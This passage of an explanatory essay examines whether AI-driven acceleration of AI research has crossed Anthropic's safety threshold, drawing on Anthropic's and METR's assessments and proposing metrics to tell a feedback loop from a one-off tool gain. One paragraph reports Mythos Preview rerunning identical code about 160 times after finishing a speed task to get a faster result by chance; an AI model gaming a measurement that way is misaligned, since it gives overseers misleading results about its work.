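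The interviews also covered less than the threshold does, because asking who made a discovery doesn't measure how much sooner it came. Suppose Ruth, the researcher from the earlier example, has an important idea while an AI assistant writes most of her code. She can truthfully say that AI had no part in the idea. But if she would otherwise have spent months programming, the company might have got the idea a year later. People's impressions of how much AI helps are also unreliable. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated the help, whereas Anthropic's conclusion would be undermined if the people interviewed had underestimated it.

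Anthropic also argues that the bend in the capability trend reflects work people did with earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for later ones. This is correct, but it also means that the trend can't show that Mythos Preview is below the threshold. The model's effect appears only in its successors, so a threshold that relies on the trend can be triggered no earlier than one development cycle after the model that crosses it. Anthropic wants the threshold to be triggered early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme, and that would require some other measurement.

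Anthropic found that the model's supposed discoveries were smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it mainly followed up positive claims, so its sample may be unrepresentative.

The company gave most weight to its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It published examples of the model's shortcomings. After finishing a task to make some code faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a faster result by chance. Another user twice asked it to check the facts in a tutorial on computer chips and still found errors afterwards.

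An outside test suggested the opposite. Evaluators gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test the same four. However, the problem was unusually easy to check, and the model showed poor judgement about which of its ideas were good.

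A model's failure to replace researchers is also weak evidence against acceleration. A model could double the pace of progress through a few narrow skills while people still did everything else. Anthropic considers this unlikely and expects it would notice such a speedup. The speedup might be harder to notice if the help were spread thinly over thousands of small tasks, which is how most people use an assistant. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

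Later models let Anthropic check whether the bend was a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend, although they were cheaper models that did not advance the frontier. According to R&D World, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 lists it at 155.5 on the company's index and Mythos Preview at 158.3, based on only 11 benchmarks. The 2.8-point gap is about ten weeks of progress at 15 points a year, which suggests a smaller jump than the highest slope ratio does.

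In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a score of 162.1. This was nominally its highest so far, but too close to Claude Mythos 5's 161.3 to count as a real difference. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not regard this as a further acceleration, though it called the picture inconclusive. The slope ratio could not have shown whether there was one, because Anthropic calculates it from frontier models and left Opus 5 out.

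Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. It had seen no "sustained" doubling of progress attributable to AI, and the model was still not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Internal measures showed that AI was meaningfully speeding up work, mostly the execution of engineering tasks rather than research judgement, and that Opus 5 had brought no sudden change. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

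METR's later assessment of Anthropic puts the company much closer to the threshold. On METR's central figures, progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI alone made it about 1.67 times as fast. Under a strict attribution clause, that would have met a 1.5x threshold but not a 2x one. Anthropic's wording is looser, because it requires a doubling that AI plausibly caused in substantial part, and METR's figures come close to meeting that condition. Much would then depend on whether the trend seemed likely to lead to more acceleration, which is where the evidence is weakest.

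### How early a threshold should fire

A low threshold gives people more time to respond. Suppose a laboratory's loop suddenly reaches a strength of 1.2, under the same simple assumptions as the earlier table. On that day, its progress speedup is still 1x because the loop has not yet produced any gains. The speedup reaches 1.5x after three and a half months and 2x after about six.

In practice, people have to measure progress over a period. Averaged from the day the loop strengthened, the speedup reaches 1.5x after about six and a half months and 2x after about ten. When the average reaches 2x, the current pace is about 3.8x, and ten months later the equation gives an infinite rate. The lower threshold provides nearly four months of extra warning, which is a lot when the whole process takes 20 months.

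The warning is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Once its threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to keep complete logs of its important AI development work, use AI to search them for security problems, and carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. A company can't finish this in a few weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and may not respond faster when AI progress speeds up.

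If models improve twice as fast, regulators and safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new capability, whether the cause is AI assistants or a larger budget for chips. Someone worried about lost preparation time should therefore want a threshold that counts acceleration from any cause, and would not regard the alarms in 2010 and 2024 as false. Detecting a loop that can continue without more staff or chips requires a different threshold. Much of the argument over 1.5x and 2x comes from using one number for both purposes.

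A low threshold is a poor test for a loop because a one-off gain can cross it, and so can a loop with a strength of one third, which never sustains itself. A threshold of 1.5x on labour would be even worse. Ordinary technical workers in METR's survey estimated the gain in the value of their work at 1.4x to 2x, so if they are right, many workplaces have already passed it.

A loop strong enough to sustain itself can also stay below the threshold for years. The calculation above assumes that every improvement helps researchers immediately. If each one takes six months to reach them, a gain needs at least 1.9 years to double at a loop strength of 1.2, according to Burtsev's result. An initial gain of 10% would then take more than four years to grow to 50%. A threshold of 1.2x would catch this loop sooner, but almost every useful tool would cross it too.

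The harm a false alarm does depends on what the company has promised to do if it crosses the threshold. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, meaning one at roughly this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The more a company stands to lose by crossing, the more reason it has to attribute a speedup to something other than AI.

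Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would reduce this problem. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. After a 1.5x speedup from any cause, a company might have to investigate and share its data with outside reviewers. It could reserve more demanding measures for when there is evidence that the gains are leading to further gains.

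### Measurements that would separate a loop from a tool gain

Repeated measurements can show whether gains are leading to further gains. The table compares a one-off gain with a feedback loop that gets stronger as models improve.

| Measurement | One-off gain from a tool | Strengthening loop |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost when researchers give up AI | Stays about the same | Grows with each new model |
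| Extra research from a newer model, with the same staff and compute | Small | Grows for each point of capability |
| Time needed for a fixed improvement in capability | Falls, then recovers as ideas get harder to find | Keeps falling |
| Share of research computing used to run AI | Rises, then levels off | Probably keeps rising |

Taking AI away is the most direct way to test how much of a speedup it caused. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. They rate this as moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and the result depends on how skilled they are. A company would learn more about AI's effect on its real work by withdrawing AI from a few randomly chosen teams for two weeks, provided it allowed for people being out of practice at working without it. One such test would show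 how much the company depends on AI, and several over a year or more would show whether that dependence was growing.

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues want, in which some teams get a newer model than others, comes closer to measuring the loop itself. It could also give a warning while the total speedup was still small. Suppose a company repeats the trial with three successive models, each three ECI points better than the last, and finds that each point adds 3% to research effort, then 6%, then 12%. After the second trial, research effort is only 1.3 times its starting level, below the 1.5x threshold. But by the earlier calculation, loop strength has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, and it reaches nearly 0.8 in the third trial, so the company would see it approaching 1.

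Ord wants leading laboratories to report the time per development cycle, but release dates are not enough to measure it. A company can halve the time between releases by putting half as much improvement into each one, so it would need to record how long its models take to gain, say, five points. It would also have to correct for growth in training compute, which shortens the cycle even without help from AI.

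Several of the 14 metrics Chan and colleagues describe provide context, including how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. This metric measures algorithmic progress directly but doesn't identify its cause, and bigger training runs can distort it. In one comparison they cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing. A company that only scaled up its training could therefore appear to have found better algorithms.

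They would also use software to record how researchers divide their time between tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. Applying Amdahl's law requires these shares, which are mostly guesses at present. If researchers moved from coding to reviewing and stayed there, review would have become the new bottleneck, as it did at the software company He and colleagues studied. If review time also began to fall while quality held up, people would be starting to drop out of the process. Surveys alone could miss this, because people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it.

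Headcount is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A laboratory might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, so staff numbers could keep rising almost until then. They would also look at how a company divides its computing between experiments and running its own models, and at the share of its research budget spent on computing. Those two figures would help settle how much labour speedups increase research effort, and would show whether AI is becoming a large input to research or is just widely used.

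No single metric is reliable, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. If a company's algorithms improved faster while its staff and experiment compute stayed level and its spending on running AI kept rising, a loop would be the most likely explanation. It would no longer be the most likely one if experiment compute had tripled over the same period. Companies already have most of the records needed to check this, but they have commercial reasons to keep them private. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the figures on computing and spending confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.
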